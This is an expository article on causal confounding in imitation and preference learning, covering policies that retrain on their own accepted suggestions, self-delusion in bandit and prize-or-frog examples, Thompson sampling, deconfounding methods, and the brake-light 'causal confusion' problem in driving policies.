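# Causal confounding in imitation and preference learning: when a policy learns from its own earlier choices

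## The problem and the terms needed to state it

Many machine-learning systems learn how to act from records of past choices. Causal confounding is a persistent risk in this kind of learning. It occurs when two things are correlated in the records because an unrecorded third thing caused both, and the system learns to treat one as a sign of the other even where the correlation no longer holds. The problem takes an unusual form when some of the recorded choices were the system's own.

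Suppose an email program suggests closing phrases. A user finishes a message to a colleague, and the program offers "Warm regards". The user would have typed "Thanks", or nothing, but presses the tab key to accept the suggestion and sends the message. Some weeks later, the company retrains the program on its users' sent mail. Nothing in the message marks the last two words as the program's, so they count as evidence that the user likes warm closings. The new version offers the phrase a little more often, more people accept it, and it becomes more common in the next batch of sent mail, even if nobody's taste has changed.

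The key press shows that the user found the phrase good enough to keep once it was on the screen, but it doesn't show that they would have picked it out of all possible closings. People are also unreliable at reporting the difference. In *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022), participants wrote reviews with a slanted suggestion system, and most said they had not noticed the slant.

Real products come close to this. In *Gmail Smart Compose*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2019) describe how Google trained its email suggestions on messages that users had composed, and added a small personal model for each user that learns from the last few months of that user's "Sent" folder. They describe no step that separates accepted suggestions from typed words. They do strip greetings and closings from the main training data, so the "Warm regards" loop is an invented case. The code editor Cursor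 handles the same kind of key press differently. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, and Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the company trains it on which suggestions people accept and reject, and releases a new version about every two hours. This loop is much faster than the email program's, but its data record the suggestion as the model's action and the key press as a person's response to it.

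### Policies, experts and preferences

A *policy* is the rule a system uses to choose its actions or words, and in practice it is usually a trained model. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) defines a language model's policy as a probability distribution over the possible replies to a prompt. The email program's policy is the part that picks a closing phrase.

The *expert* is the person or stronger model whose choices the policy is meant to imitate. In the email case, the expert is the user. The simplest way to imitate is *behaviour cloning*, which records what the expert did in a set of situations and trains the policy to reproduce those actions, without consulting the expert again. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, point out that this assumes the learner can observe everything the expert used in deciding.

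In *preference learning*, a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use many such picks to train a reward model, which predicts the answer people will prefer, and then train the policy to produce answers that score well. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe this in the terms of a medical trial. The prompt and the pair of answers are the treatment, and the person's pick is the outcome. As in a trial, the data include an outcome only for the treatment somebody received, so what the person would pick from a different pair must be inferred.

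Something is *exogenous* if it originates outside the system being trained and does not depend on that system's earlier behaviour. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives hospital examples. An ageing population changes the mix of patients whatever software the hospital runs, so that change is exogenous. Changes in who arrives and when are not exogenous if they result from a model that sorts patients by urgency. In the email program, a closing phrase is exogenous if the user typed it unprompted, but not if the user accepted it as a suggestion. Retraining treats both kinds of phrase the same way.

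A *confounder* is a variable that affects two quantities and so makes one look informative about the other, or look like its cause.

### Seeing an action and setting it

A causal graph has a node for each quantity and an arrow from each cause to its effect. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, use a hockey example that, simplified, has three nodes: the player's health, whether the player shoots, and whether a goal follows. Arrows run from the shot to the goal, from health to the shot (an injured player holds back), and from health to the goal (an injured player's shot fails). Health is a common cause of shooting and scoring, so it is a confounder for a coach whose notes list only shots and goals.

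Suppose the player is close to the goal, is fit half the time and injured otherwise, and shoots exactly when fit. A fit player's shot scores half the time, and an injured player's shot never does. A coach who *sees* a shot can infer that the player is fit and should expect a goal with probability one half. If the coach instead *orders* a shot without knowing the player's condition, the order gives no information about that condition, and the probability of a goal drops to one quarter. The action is the same in both cases, so a record containing only "shot" would not distinguish them.

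In the notation for this difference, plain *a* means that someone observed the action *a*, and *do(a)* means that someone set it from outside. *Conditioning* means updating on the observed action, including what it reveals about its causes. Setting the action is an *intervention*, which erases every arrow on the graph that points into the action and leaves the arrows that lead out of it. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) illustrates the difference with a garden sprinkler whose running time depends on the season. A sprinkler found running is evidence about the time of year, but one that the farmer has just switched on by hand is not, though the pavement gets equally wet.

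Statistics alone cannot determine which way the arrows in a causal graph point. Kaddour and colleagues show two graphs of the sprinkler example, one with its arrows reversed, that fit the same data equally well, even though slippery pavement does not cause rain. Telling *a* from *do(a)* therefore requires knowing how the action came about. This should be easy for a policy's own actions, since the operator knows at the time which choices the policy made. That information is lost only if nobody records it or if it isn't used in training.

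That is why learning from one's own actions is harmless in many settings. Schulte and Poupart argue that an athlete who learns from experience knows whether a shot came from a healthy body, so no common cause is hidden from the athlete. Confounding becomes a risk for a coach, who learns from another person's record and sees less than that person did. Their argument assumes that the agent has access to the causes of its own actions. The email program meets this condition when it makes a suggestion, but no longer meets it at retraining, because by then its own choice looks like someone else's.

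### Three routes back to the policy

A policy's choices can return to it as context during a run, as examples in the next training set, or as the options on which people record their preferences.

Return *as context* happens within a single run. A language model produces text piece by piece, computing each piece from all the text so far, including its own output. A driving policy with a memory may take its recent steering as input. In *Shaking the foundations*, a DeepMind report, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) argue that a model's past outputs should be treated as interventions and the user's words as observations. A model that does not distinguish them will treat its own guess as evidence about facts it never knew. This error is called *self-delusion*, and its effect can be calculated in a guessing game with two boxes. It involves no retraining, so it can end with the run unless somebody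 saves the text.

If somebody does, the choices can return *as training examples*, as in the email program's case. Ortega and colleagues mention the extreme version, in which a language model writes a great deal of text that then joins the web text used for the next round of training. They write that relearning from it "will only confirm the model's biases". *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) describes a milder version with photographs. A tagging model tends to label female doctors as nurses. Some users let it tag their pictures, others tag by hand, and the developer later collects both kinds from the internet as training data.

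Whether the bias then grows depends partly on how the model picks its labels. Suppose two thirds of the existing tags on photographs of health workers read "nurse", and nothing visible in the photographs separates doctors from nurses. A model that always gives the most likely label will tag every new picture "nurse" and raise that share. If the model instead gives labels in proportion to what it has seen, the share will stay at about two thirds. Fresh tags from people also counteract the growth. A policy can therefore train on its own output without its bias continuing to grow, and the word "only" in the DeepMind warning fits a data set with little fresh human input better than one with a lot.

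One precaution is to mark machine output and exclude it from the training data. According to Taori and Hashimoto, Google researchers began watermarking their translation system's output because they worried that the system would train on its own translations. Such a filter misses suggestions that people accept. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of stories that people wrote with predictive text, points out that a watermark would not help there, because the person wrote the text word by word with the suggestions on display.

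Return *as options* is the subtlest of the three because the person does choose. Developers deliberately have the policy write the answers, people compare them, and the reward model learns from the comparisons. Lambert reports that comparisons work best when the answers come from the model in training or a closely related one, because each model has its own patterns of writing and feedback on another model's patterns transfers less well. The drawback is that the policy determines which answers people can choose from. The preferred answer is better than the alternatives shown, but all of them may be wrong. If a policy opens every answer with a compliment, comparing its answers cannot reveal that people dislike compliments. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore treat recorded preferences as depending jointly on the model's habits of answering, the features of the answers, and the circumstances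 of the people who asked.

### Hidden knowledge and misread actions

Researchers in this field tend to use "confounding" for two different problems. In one, the expert knew something that the learner cannot observe, and in the other, the learner draws wrong inferences from its own actions. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that contains both.

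Human drivers who hear a forecast of ice slow down, even where no ice is visible on the road. A self-driving car learns from recordings of their driving but never gets the forecast. Two stretches of road may look identical to the car, yet the drivers went slowly on one and fast on the other, and nothing in the car's input explains the difference. This problem of hidden knowledge is already in the training data before the car starts driving. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) distinguishes hidden factors that guide the expert's decisions from factors that neither expert nor learner can see but that still create misleading correlations in the records. The forecast is of the first kind.

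A car that copies the drivers under these conditions can do no better than mix their behaviours, driving fast on some occasions and slowly on others regardless of ice. The natural fix is to give it a memory of the whole drive, so that it can infer whether there is ice. This works very well on the drivers' records. A driver who has been going fast for ten minutes had presumably heard that there was no ice, so the car learns to treat past high speed as evidence of a clear road. But when the car drives alone, it chooses a high speed without any information about ice, then takes its own past speed as evidence that the road is clear and keeps driving fast.

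Memory, added to make up for what the expert knew and the learner cannot see, has led the learner to misread its own action as evidence. Hidden knowledge often creates the conditions for this error, called self-delusion. If the learner could see everything that guided the expert, its own actions could not be false evidence about anything hidden, and conditioning on them would give the same answer as intervening. Ortega and colleagues therefore go too far when they say in a footnote that self-delusion is unrelated to the ordinary confounding of observational data. The two errors are still distinct, since confounding concerns what the expert's records leave out, while self-delusion concerns how the learner uses its own record.

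The email program can go wrong in the same way. A user might sign off with a bare "Regards" after a quarrel the program knows nothing about. In a long exchange, an earlier "Regards" is good evidence of tension if the user typed it, but weak evidence if the program suggested it and the user accepted it in a hurry. A program that cannot distinguish the two cases will keep proposing cold closings even when the correspondents are on excellent terms.

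A third difficulty, *covariate shift*, can look much the same from outside. It is a difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy meets when it acts. A cloned policy makes small mistakes, which lead it into situations the expert never encountered, where it has no examples to follow. Vuorio and colleagues call this a qualitatively different issue, since it arises even when nothing is hidden. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), a robotics paper, notes that some researchers have attributed to covariate shift what others call causal confusion. The standard remedy for covariate shift is to ask the expert what to do in the situations the learner has reached. This also works against self-delusion, so its success does not show which problem the policy had.

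## A guessing game and a bandit: what changes when the model chooses the action

Self-delusion can occur in a game with two boxes and a single choice. One box holds a prize and the other a frog, and the two arrangements are equally likely. Ortega and colleagues call this the prize-or-frog problem. An expert who knows where the prize is plays many rounds and always opens the box with the prize. The record lists which box the expert opened and what was in it, and a model learns to predict both.

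θ is the number of the box with the prize, *a* is the box the player opens, and *o* is what is inside. The model predicts well. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of one half. Once the expert opens box 1, the model predicts a prize with certainty and is right, because this expert never opens the wrong box.

Now let the model play in the expert's place, without knowing θ. Its own predictions give each box one half, so it picks at random, and say it picks box 1. If it conditions on that choice, as it did when the expert was playing, Bayes' rule gives

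P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

The model now assigns a probability of 1 to finding a prize. If it had picked box 2, it would have assigned the same probability to a prize there, even though half of all such guesses end with a frog.

The mistake is in the factors 1 and 0. These are the probabilities that the *expert* opens box 1 when the prize is in box 1 and when it is in box 2. The model's pick came from a random draw, which had the same chance of landing on box 1 wherever the prize was. Both factors should therefore be one half:

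P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½.

The probability of finding a prize is then 1 × ½ + 0 × ½, which is also one half.

This correction relies on knowing that the prize was in place before the choice. If a host instead waits for the player to choose and then puts the prize in that box, the causal arrow runs from *a* to θ. Setting the action then determines where the prize is, and the player is right to be certain of winning.

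Conditioning and intervening also give the same result if the model knows θ before it chooses. Conditioning went wrong only by changing the probability of θ, which can't change once θ is known. Ortega and colleagues expect little harm in the many practical domains where a model's observations nearly identify the task.

### Learning from effects

The same comparison works for any hidden fact and any action, including noisy ones. After the model has acted and seen the result, the two ways of updating are

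conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

where ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still have to be scaled to add up to one. The only difference is the term P(a | θ), the probability that an expert who knew θ would have acted this way. The action itself stays in the last term of both formulas, because the model has to know which box it opened to make sense of what it found there.

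Suppose the model opens box 1 and finds the frog. Under the second formula, the probability of θ = 1 falls to zero, which correctly places the prize in box 2. The first formula breaks down because it gives zero for both boxes. Box 1 held a frog, and an expert would have opened box 2 if the prize were there. In this sense, a model can learn only from the effects of its actions, such as finding the frog, and not from its own decision to open box 1.

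*A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (Ortega and Braun, 2008) makes the same point with a statistician who is modelling a series of numbers. She observes the first number, then uses her model to simulate the second. She would never add the simulated number to her data, since it only reflects what the model already assumed. But if the source of the series then produces the third number in response to her simulated one, she can't ignore the second. When she updates her model, she should use the second number to work out how likely the third was, but leave out how likely the second was.

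Most engineers who build controllers or reinforcement-learning systems never have to think about this, because their models treat an action as an input chosen from outside the model, with no probability of its own. The term P(a | θ) never appears, so they get the second formula automatically. The problem arises when one model both predicts an expert's actions and generates actions in the expert's place, as an imitator does.

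### The Bayesian control rule and Thompson sampling

Ortega and Braun described the correct update in 2008, before the DeepMind report. They start with a collection of ready-made experts, each suited to one possible environment, and look for a single agent that stays as close as possible, on average, to the expert for the environment it is actually in. They measure closeness by relative entropy, the average number of extra bits needed to encode the right expert's behaviour with the agent's probabilities. The solution is ordinary Bayesian updating on everything the agent sees if it only watches, but if it acts, the solution is what they call the *Bayesian control rule*. The agent updates its beliefs on observations only, draws one environment at random according to those beliefs, does what the expert for that environment would do, and repeats.

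A simulation in Ortega and Braun (2009), *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*, compares an agent that follows the rule with one that counts its own outputs as evidence. In one of two possible worlds, the suitable expert outputs a 1 nine times out of ten, and the world returns a 1 six times out of ten. In the other, zeros and ones swap places. The agent that followed the rule always found the right world. The other agent sometimes settled on the wrong one, because each of its own outputs changed the odds between the worlds by a factor of nine, while each reply from the world changed them by a factor of only 1.5.

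Drawing a hypothesis at random and acting on it is called *Thompson sampling*. Thompson proposed it in 1933 for comparing two drugs, as Ortega and Braun (2013) recount in *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference*. If the first drug has a probability P of being the better one, given the evidence so far, a share P of the next patients should receive it. A good drug with an unlucky start then stays in the trial, and fewer patients get the worse drug as evidence accumulates. Researchers had mostly treated this as a useful rule of thumb, but Ortega and Braun derived it from the problem of imitating an expert when you don't know which expert is the right one. They also give an intuitive reason for dropping the action term, which is that an agent learns from observations that can surprise it, and actions it chose itself can't.

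The proof that the control rule ends up acting like the right expert needs two conditions. The evidence against a wrong hypothesis must not vary too widely from run to run, and two environments that look identical under the right policy must require the same policy. Even then, the rule can be slow. In an example from the 2008 paper, one environment gives a reward only after *k* consecutive presses of button A, and the other only after *k* consecutive presses of button B. An ideal planner presses A *k* times and then knows which environment it is in. The control rule draws a new hypothesis before every press, so it mixes the buttons at random and needs about 2^k presses to get an unbroken run. For *k* = 10, that is roughly a thousand presses instead of ten. The rule did well on less contrived problems. In simulations with ten slot-machine levers, it eventually matched Gittins indices, a method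 that plans its exploration in advance and took several hours to compute, though the rule collected less reward at the start.

### Five arms and a losing pull

The two-box game ends after one choice. To see how the error builds up, Ortega and colleagues use a *bandit*, a slot machine with several arms that pay out at different rates. One of their five arms, θ, pays with probability 0.75, and the others each pay with probability 0.25. The expert knows which arm is best but doesn't always pull it, choosing it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The model has learned all these numbers but isn't told which arm is best, so it starts by giving each arm a 0.20 probability of being the best.

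Suppose the model pulls arm 1 and wins nothing. If it conditions on the pull, the weight for "arm 1 is best" is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, and the weight for each other arm is 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. The five weights add up to 0.45, so the probability that arm 1 is best rises to 0.15 / 0.45, or about 0.33. If the model treats the pull as an intervention, the weights are 0.25 for arm 1 and 0.75 for each of the others. They add up to 3.25, so the probability for arm 1 falls to about 0.08.

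Losing should never count in an arm's favour, but here it does, because an expert's pull is strong evidence and a payout is weak evidence. An expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best one, while a loss is only three times as likely if it isn't. Each losing pull therefore doubles the odds of that arm against any other, and a losing streak makes the model steadily more confident:

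| Pulls of arm 1 so far | Belief in arm 1, conditioning | Belief in arm 1, intervening |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| One loss | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Two losses | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Three losses | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| One win | 0.82 | 0.43 |

A wrong belief of this kind can sustain itself. If arm 1 is best but the model has become almost sure that arm 3 is, it will pull arm 3 in 60% of rounds and arm 1 in 10%. Averaged over its pulls and payouts, the odds of arm 3 against arm 1 typically grow by a factor of about 1.7 per round. The payouts alone would shrink those odds by about a third per round, but the model's own pulls outweigh them. A model stuck in this way wins 30% of its rounds, compared with 35% for pulling arms at random and 55% for the expert.

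The DeepMind report shows three runs of 20 rounds for each method, with arm 1 as the best arm. Under conditioning, the model pulled arm 3 nineteen times in one run, spent most of its pulls on arm 2 in another, and settled on arm 1 in the third. Under intervening, it tried several arms early in all three runs and pulled arm 1 in at least eight of the last ten rounds of each. These six runs illustrate the difference but are too few to estimate how often conditioning goes wrong.

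There is better evidence that trained networks behave like the first formula without being programmed to. Vuorio and colleagues used behaviour cloning to train a neural network with a memory on the same bandit, with episodes of 100 rounds and ten separate training runs. The network's choices closely matched those of the conditioning formula. As a result, it played poorly when choosing its own actions, even though it predicted the expert's games very well. A shortage of data can't explain this, because the network had an unlimited supply of new expert games to learn from.

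How much damage this does depends on how strong the evidence from the pull is compared with the evidence from the payoff. If the best arm paid 99% of the time and the others 1%, a single loss would outweigh the factor of six from the pull, and even a conditioning model would put the chance that the arm is best at between 1% and 2%. If instead the expert never made a mistake, one pull would make the model certain that the arm is best, and no number of losses would change that. Vuorio and colleagues therefore expect the worst delusions where the expert is consistent and the environment is noisy. This is awkward for people who collect demonstrations, because they usually want a consistent expert.

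### Factual and counterfactual teaching

In the bandit, we can write the right formula because we know all the probabilities. A developer training a neural network usually doesn't know them, and can't delete a term from a calculation the network performs implicitly. Ortega and colleagues avoid this problem by changing what the network trains on.

Their procedure needs an expert who is present during training. At the start of each game, the expert learns which arm is best and the learner doesn't. Every round then goes as follows:

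1. The learner gives a probability for each action that the expert might choose next.
2. It draws an action from those probabilities and carries it out.
3. The expert, who knows θ and has seen the same game so far, reveals which action they would have taken. The learner's penalty is larger the less probability it gave to that action.
4. The learner predicts the result of its own action, the environment produces the real result, and the learner receives a second penalty for any error in that prediction.

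The paper calls the signal in step 4 *factual teaching* because it concerns something that happened. It calls the signal in step 3 *counterfactual teaching* because the expert's action never takes place. In step 3, the learner's penalty depends only on the probability it gave the expert's action, not on the action it drew. The expert's answer never enters the history that the learner sees. This matters because the answer contains information about θ that the learner won't have once it plays alone.

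A count shows why this works. If the learner opens with arm 1 in 2,000 training games, without knowing the best arm, each of the five arms is best in about 400 of them. The opening pull loses in 100 of the 400 games where arm 1 is best and in 300 of the 400 for each other arm, which makes 1,300 losing starts. In those games, the expert will name arm 1 as the next pull about 180 times (60% of the 100 and 10% of the 1,200). A learner that fits these answers will give arm 1 a probability of about 14%, exactly matching the intervening formula. The network doesn't need to represent interventions to do this. The pulls in its training histories are its own, made without knowledge of θ, so they carry no information about θ and the network learns to give them no weight as evidence.

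The network must be able to tell which entries in a history are its own. In the bandit, it can tell from the order, since pulls and payouts alternate. When either the network or the environment might produce the next symbol, each symbol effectively has two versions, one the network observes and one it chooses. Three yes-or-no symbols then have 64 possible histories instead of eight, and training has to cover both versions of each symbol.

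The procedure resembles DAgger, an earlier algorithm that queries the expert to counter covariate shift. If nothing is hidden, a learner that can reproduce the expert's choices perfectly gains little from these queries. But when θ is hidden, neither a more powerful network nor more expert games removes the bias.

### Why recordings are not enough

Now suppose the expert is unavailable and the developer tries to run the same procedure using only recordings. The learner predicts the first pull in a recording, receives its penalty, and draws an action of its own. If it draws arm 2 where the expert pulled arm 4, the recording is of no further use, because it doesn't show what reward arm 2 would have given or what the expert would have advised after seeing that result.

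Switching to a recording that does begin with arm 2 doesn't help, because that recording comes from a different mix of hidden facts than the learner's own game. The expert in it probably chose arm 2 because it was the best arm.

The earlier count shows how large the difference is. In 2,000 recorded games, each arm is the best in 400. The expert opens with arm 1 in 240 of the games where arm 1 is best, and 60 of those pulls lose. For each of the other four arms, the expert opens with arm 1 in 40 of the games where that arm is best, and 30 of those pulls lose. So 180 recordings begin with a losing pull of arm 1, and arm 1 is the best arm in a third of them. Among the learner's own games that began this way, it was the best in one of every thirteen. Ten times as many recordings would multiply every count by ten and leave the third unchanged, which is why Ortega and colleagues insist that the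 problem isn't a shortage of data.

In the prize-or-frog game, every recording shows the expert opening a box and finding a prize. The recordings fit the true story, in which the expert knows which box holds the frog and avoids it. They fit equally well a story in which both boxes hold prizes and the expert picks at random. A blind guess wins half the time in the first story and every time in the second. More recordings can't distinguish the two stories, so finding the right one requires knowledge from outside the recordings.

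### What later methods assume

Ortega and colleagues left imitation from recordings as an open problem and expected any solution to need assumptions about the hidden variable. Later work has found several sets of assumptions that help, some much more realistic than others.

The recordings alone can be enough if each one is long and its hidden fact never changes. In a thousand-round recording of the bandit expert, one arm will account for about 600 pulls and is almost certainly the best arm. The recording also shows how often each arm paid. A learner can compare its own winnings with the payout rates in each recording, give more weight to the recordings that match, and act as the experts in those recordings did. It never counts its own choice of arm as evidence. Vuorio and colleagues prove that this recovers the correct interventional policy, given infinitely many recordings of infinite length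 in which the expert tries every action in every situation again and again. The careless bandit expert tries every arm, but the theorem doesn't apply to the prize-or-frog expert because it never opens the wrong box.

Another group of methods borrows from economics. Shao's Oxford thesis, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2025), gives the example of airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise in the holidays, so a program that learns from past data may conclude that higher prices cause higher sales. Fuel costs can serve as an *instrumental variable* because they change ticket prices but have no direct effect on how many people want to fly. The changes in sales that follow fuel-driven price changes therefore show how price affects sales. Shao states that hidden confounders make additional assumptions necessary, and that instruments are one popular choice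 of assumption.

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* uses the earlier part of a recording as the instrument to correct for noise that neither expert nor learner can see, such as gusts of wind that disturb a robot's position and movements at the same time. If the noise dies out after *k* steps, whatever happened more than *k* steps ago is independent of the current gust but still helps to predict the current situation. The method first learns to simulate the last *k* steps from the older history, then fits a policy to the simulated versions. It assumes that the noise simply adds to the expert's action and that the user knows *k* or an upper limit for it, which the data generally can't confirm. According to the paper, these assumptions often fail in healthcare, where confounding is typically non-linear. With 40 recordings of 500 steps each,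 the method outperformed the methods it was compared with on a ticket-pricing simulation and three simulated robots, but its advantage shrank as *k* grew towards 20.

This solves a different problem from the one in the bandit. It aims for the expert's average action *given the whole history*, which includes past actions. When the learner plays alone, those actions are its own, so the method can remove the noise without removing the self-delusion. Its performance guarantee also weakens when more of the expert's knowledge can't be inferred from the history. On the first pull of the bandit, the history contains no information about the best arm, so the guarantee is weak there.

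*Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) also works from recordings alone and doesn't need instruments. It recovers the expert's policy by using noisy measurements as *proxies*, which are traces of the state that the learner can't observe directly. This requires recordings that contain suitable measurements, and the two-box game has none.

The remaining methods also let the learner act in the environment, but without an expert to consult. In the practical version of their approach, Vuorio and colleagues have the learner explore first. A network learns to infer the hidden fact from how the environment responds, and because the exploring learner doesn't know that fact, its actions can't reveal it. The researchers then run this network over the expert's recordings to estimate the hidden fact in each, and clone the expert's actions with the estimates as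 an added input. They tested this on a moon lander with two controls that might be swapped, a running robot with a hidden target speed and a four-legged robot with a hidden destination. It clearly beat ordinary behaviour cloning in all three. It matched DAgger, which could consult an expert, in two and came close in the third, where the robot sometimes set off in the wrong direction.

The method assumes that the hidden fact stays the same throughout a run, but the paper points out that a car passes through many stretches of road, each with its own conditions. The method also requires exploration to be low-risk. Trying out arms on a simulated slot machine is harmless, but a half-trained car that has to learn about ice by driving on it could crash.

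The method in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) requires a different kind of knowledge, a correct causal diagram of the system. In one experiment, an ant-shaped robot crosses a maze in a hidden wind. The wind disturbs the robot's compass, and the compass readings correlate with the expert's turns in the recordings. A robot that copies this pattern turns into walls when the wind changes. A test on the causal diagram shows that the robot should ignore the compass and use its position, joint angles and speeds. The full test is impractical for tasks of a thousand steps or more, so the researchers apply it to a short window of recent steps. This is valid if influences fade within the window and the causal structure stays the same over time.

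The two new methods reached about 90% of the expert's success rate on average, while methods that ignored the diagram almost always failed. Even with the correct inputs, behaviour cloning fell from 89% of the expert's success rate in a medium maze to 31% in the longest task, because small errors accumulated. The new methods avoid this by also training on the learner's own attempts. One of them rewards each expert step with 1 and each learner step with 0, so it works only if the training data record who took each step.

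## The brake light: driving and robot policies that copy their last action

In the bandit, the expert knew something the learner couldn't see. But a policy can also learn to follow its own last action when it sees everything the expert used. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate this with two policies trained to imitate the same driving recordings. One gets camera images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other gets the same images with the dashboard masked. Both predict the recorded driving accurately, but only the policy with the masked dashboard drives well, because the other has learned to brake when the light is on.

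Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, and the driver brakes in 200 of them, in ten separate stops for pedestrians. In each frame, the brake light shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong in two frames per stop, the one where braking starts and the one just after it ends. That makes 20 errors, or 98% accuracy. But a car that follows this rule and starts with the light off will never brake.

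The car treats the brake light as a cause of braking, when it is an effect. Testing the car on more recordings won't expose the mistake, because the light predicts braking just as well in them. De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification, but most later papers call it *causal confusion*, after the title of their paper. When a policy follows its own previous action, robotics researchers also call it the *copycat problem*. The telltale sign of causal confusion is that a policy performs worse when it gets more information.

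### Adding the previous action to the input

De Haan and colleagues looked for this sign in five simulated tasks: a car that has to rock its way up a hill, a hopping robot, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task, they trained a policy to imitate an expert program, once with the expert's previous action added to the input and once without. In the Atari games, the previous action appeared as a small number in a corner of the screen.

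All the policies predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. When policies did not see the previous action, their scores approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew. Policies that also received the previous action as input needed many more demonstrations to reach the same scores, or never reached them. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action predicted the expert's actions better but scored lower when it played.

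The researchers had added the shortcut to these tasks themselves. For a more natural case, they reproduced a result from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019). Policies learned to drive in the video game GTA V from an overhead view of the traffic, and some also received the car's own recent path.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
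| Validation perplexity (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts, in this case on recordings it did not train on. The policy with history predicted better than the one without but drove worse, covering just over half the distance. Ordinary overfitting can't explain this, since it would also have made the predictions worse. The collision counts have such wide margins that they would prove little by themselves.

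Wang and colleagues reported that adding the path hurt cloned policies, but they expected it to help methods that plan ahead or learn from rewards. De Haan and colleagues later proposed the causal explanation. The numbers fit that explanation but don't prove that this particular policy was copying its past movements.

### A search over causal graphs

A learner that knew which inputs caused the expert's actions could ignore the rest, but recordings alone may not reveal which ones did. On the hill task, de Haan and colleagues measured how much information each input carries about the expert's action. The previous action carried 0.65 bits, more than one of the two true causes (0.38) and slightly less than the other (0.71). A standard test for causes measures how much information each input adds once the previous situation and action are known. All three values fell below 0.03 bits, which would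 mean that none of the inputs is a cause. The test fails because the previous situation and action fully determine the car's current position and speed, which therefore add no new information.

Their remedy is to train a policy for every possible set of causes and then try the policies out. Each of *n* inputs may or may not be a cause, so there are 2^n candidate causal graphs, and a single network covers them all. For each training example, the researchers draw a graph at random, blank out the inputs it marks as irrelevant, and give the network a list of the inputs that remain. The network thus learns to imitate the expert from any subset of inputs.

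Finding the right subset requires an intervention. One option is to let the policy act for a whole episode with a randomly drawn graph and record its total score. A regression estimates how much each input raises or lowers the score, and later draws favour the inputs that raise it. The other option is to run the candidate policies, pick out the situations where they disagree most, and ask the expert what they would do there. The researchers then choose the graph whose policy best matches the expert's answers.

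The search by score found the true causes on the hill and hopping tasks. Within tens of episodes, it performed nearly as well as policies that had never seen the previous action. In the Atari games, where no single pixel is a cause, another network first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers. The search then improved the scores in all three games, and in Pong and UpNDown it matched the policies that had never seen the previous action.

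Asking the expert closed only part of the gap on the hill and hopping tasks, but it took far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed hundreds of answers for the hill task and tens of thousands for the hopping robot. In the Atari games, the expert's answers didn't help. De Haan and colleagues suspect that agreement with the expert is a poor proxy for a high score.

The method depends on inputs that keep causes and irrelevant factors separate. When the researchers mixed the three inputs of the hill task together, the results got worse. The version that worked better also needs a measure of success, which someone with only recordings of an expert doesn't have. All these tests used shortcuts the researchers had added on purpose, so they don't show whether the search would have fixed the GTA driver.

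### Causal confusion or covariate shift

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, agree that cloned cars copy their last action but reject the causal explanation. In de Haan's causal graph, the confounder is the previous situation together with the previous action. Spencer and colleagues object that the recordings contain both, so nothing is hidden. If *s* is the whole situation the learner sees, then P(a | do(s)) = P(a | s), and there is no confounding by the textbook definition. With unlimited data that cover every situation, a sufficiently flexible clone would learn the expert's true rule. In their view, real clones fail because the data are limited or the model can't represent the expert's rule (a *misspecified* model). Such a clone must make some errors, and it makes them in situations that are rare in the recordings but common once it drives.

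The two camps are talking about different quantities. For the brake light alone, seeing it on and setting it on give different predictions about braking. Drivers are usually braking when the light is on, but switching the bulb on by hand wouldn't make anyone brake. For the whole frame, which includes the pedestrian and the light, seeing and setting give the same prediction. In recorded frames with a pedestrian and the light off, the driver always brakes, and would also brake if someone had unscrewed the bulb. Spencer and colleagues are therefore right that a learner that fits the recordings perfectly will ignore the light.

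Imperfect learners are another matter. Suppose the network misreads 3% of frames, either missing a pedestrian or reporting one who isn't there. Three rules then do as follows on the 1,000 recorded frames and on the road:

| Rule | Errors in the recording | When the car drives itself |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the light | 20 | Never brakes |
| Trust the camera, ignore the light | 30 | Brakes in 97% of frames with a pedestrian |
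| Best use of both | 16 | Never brakes |

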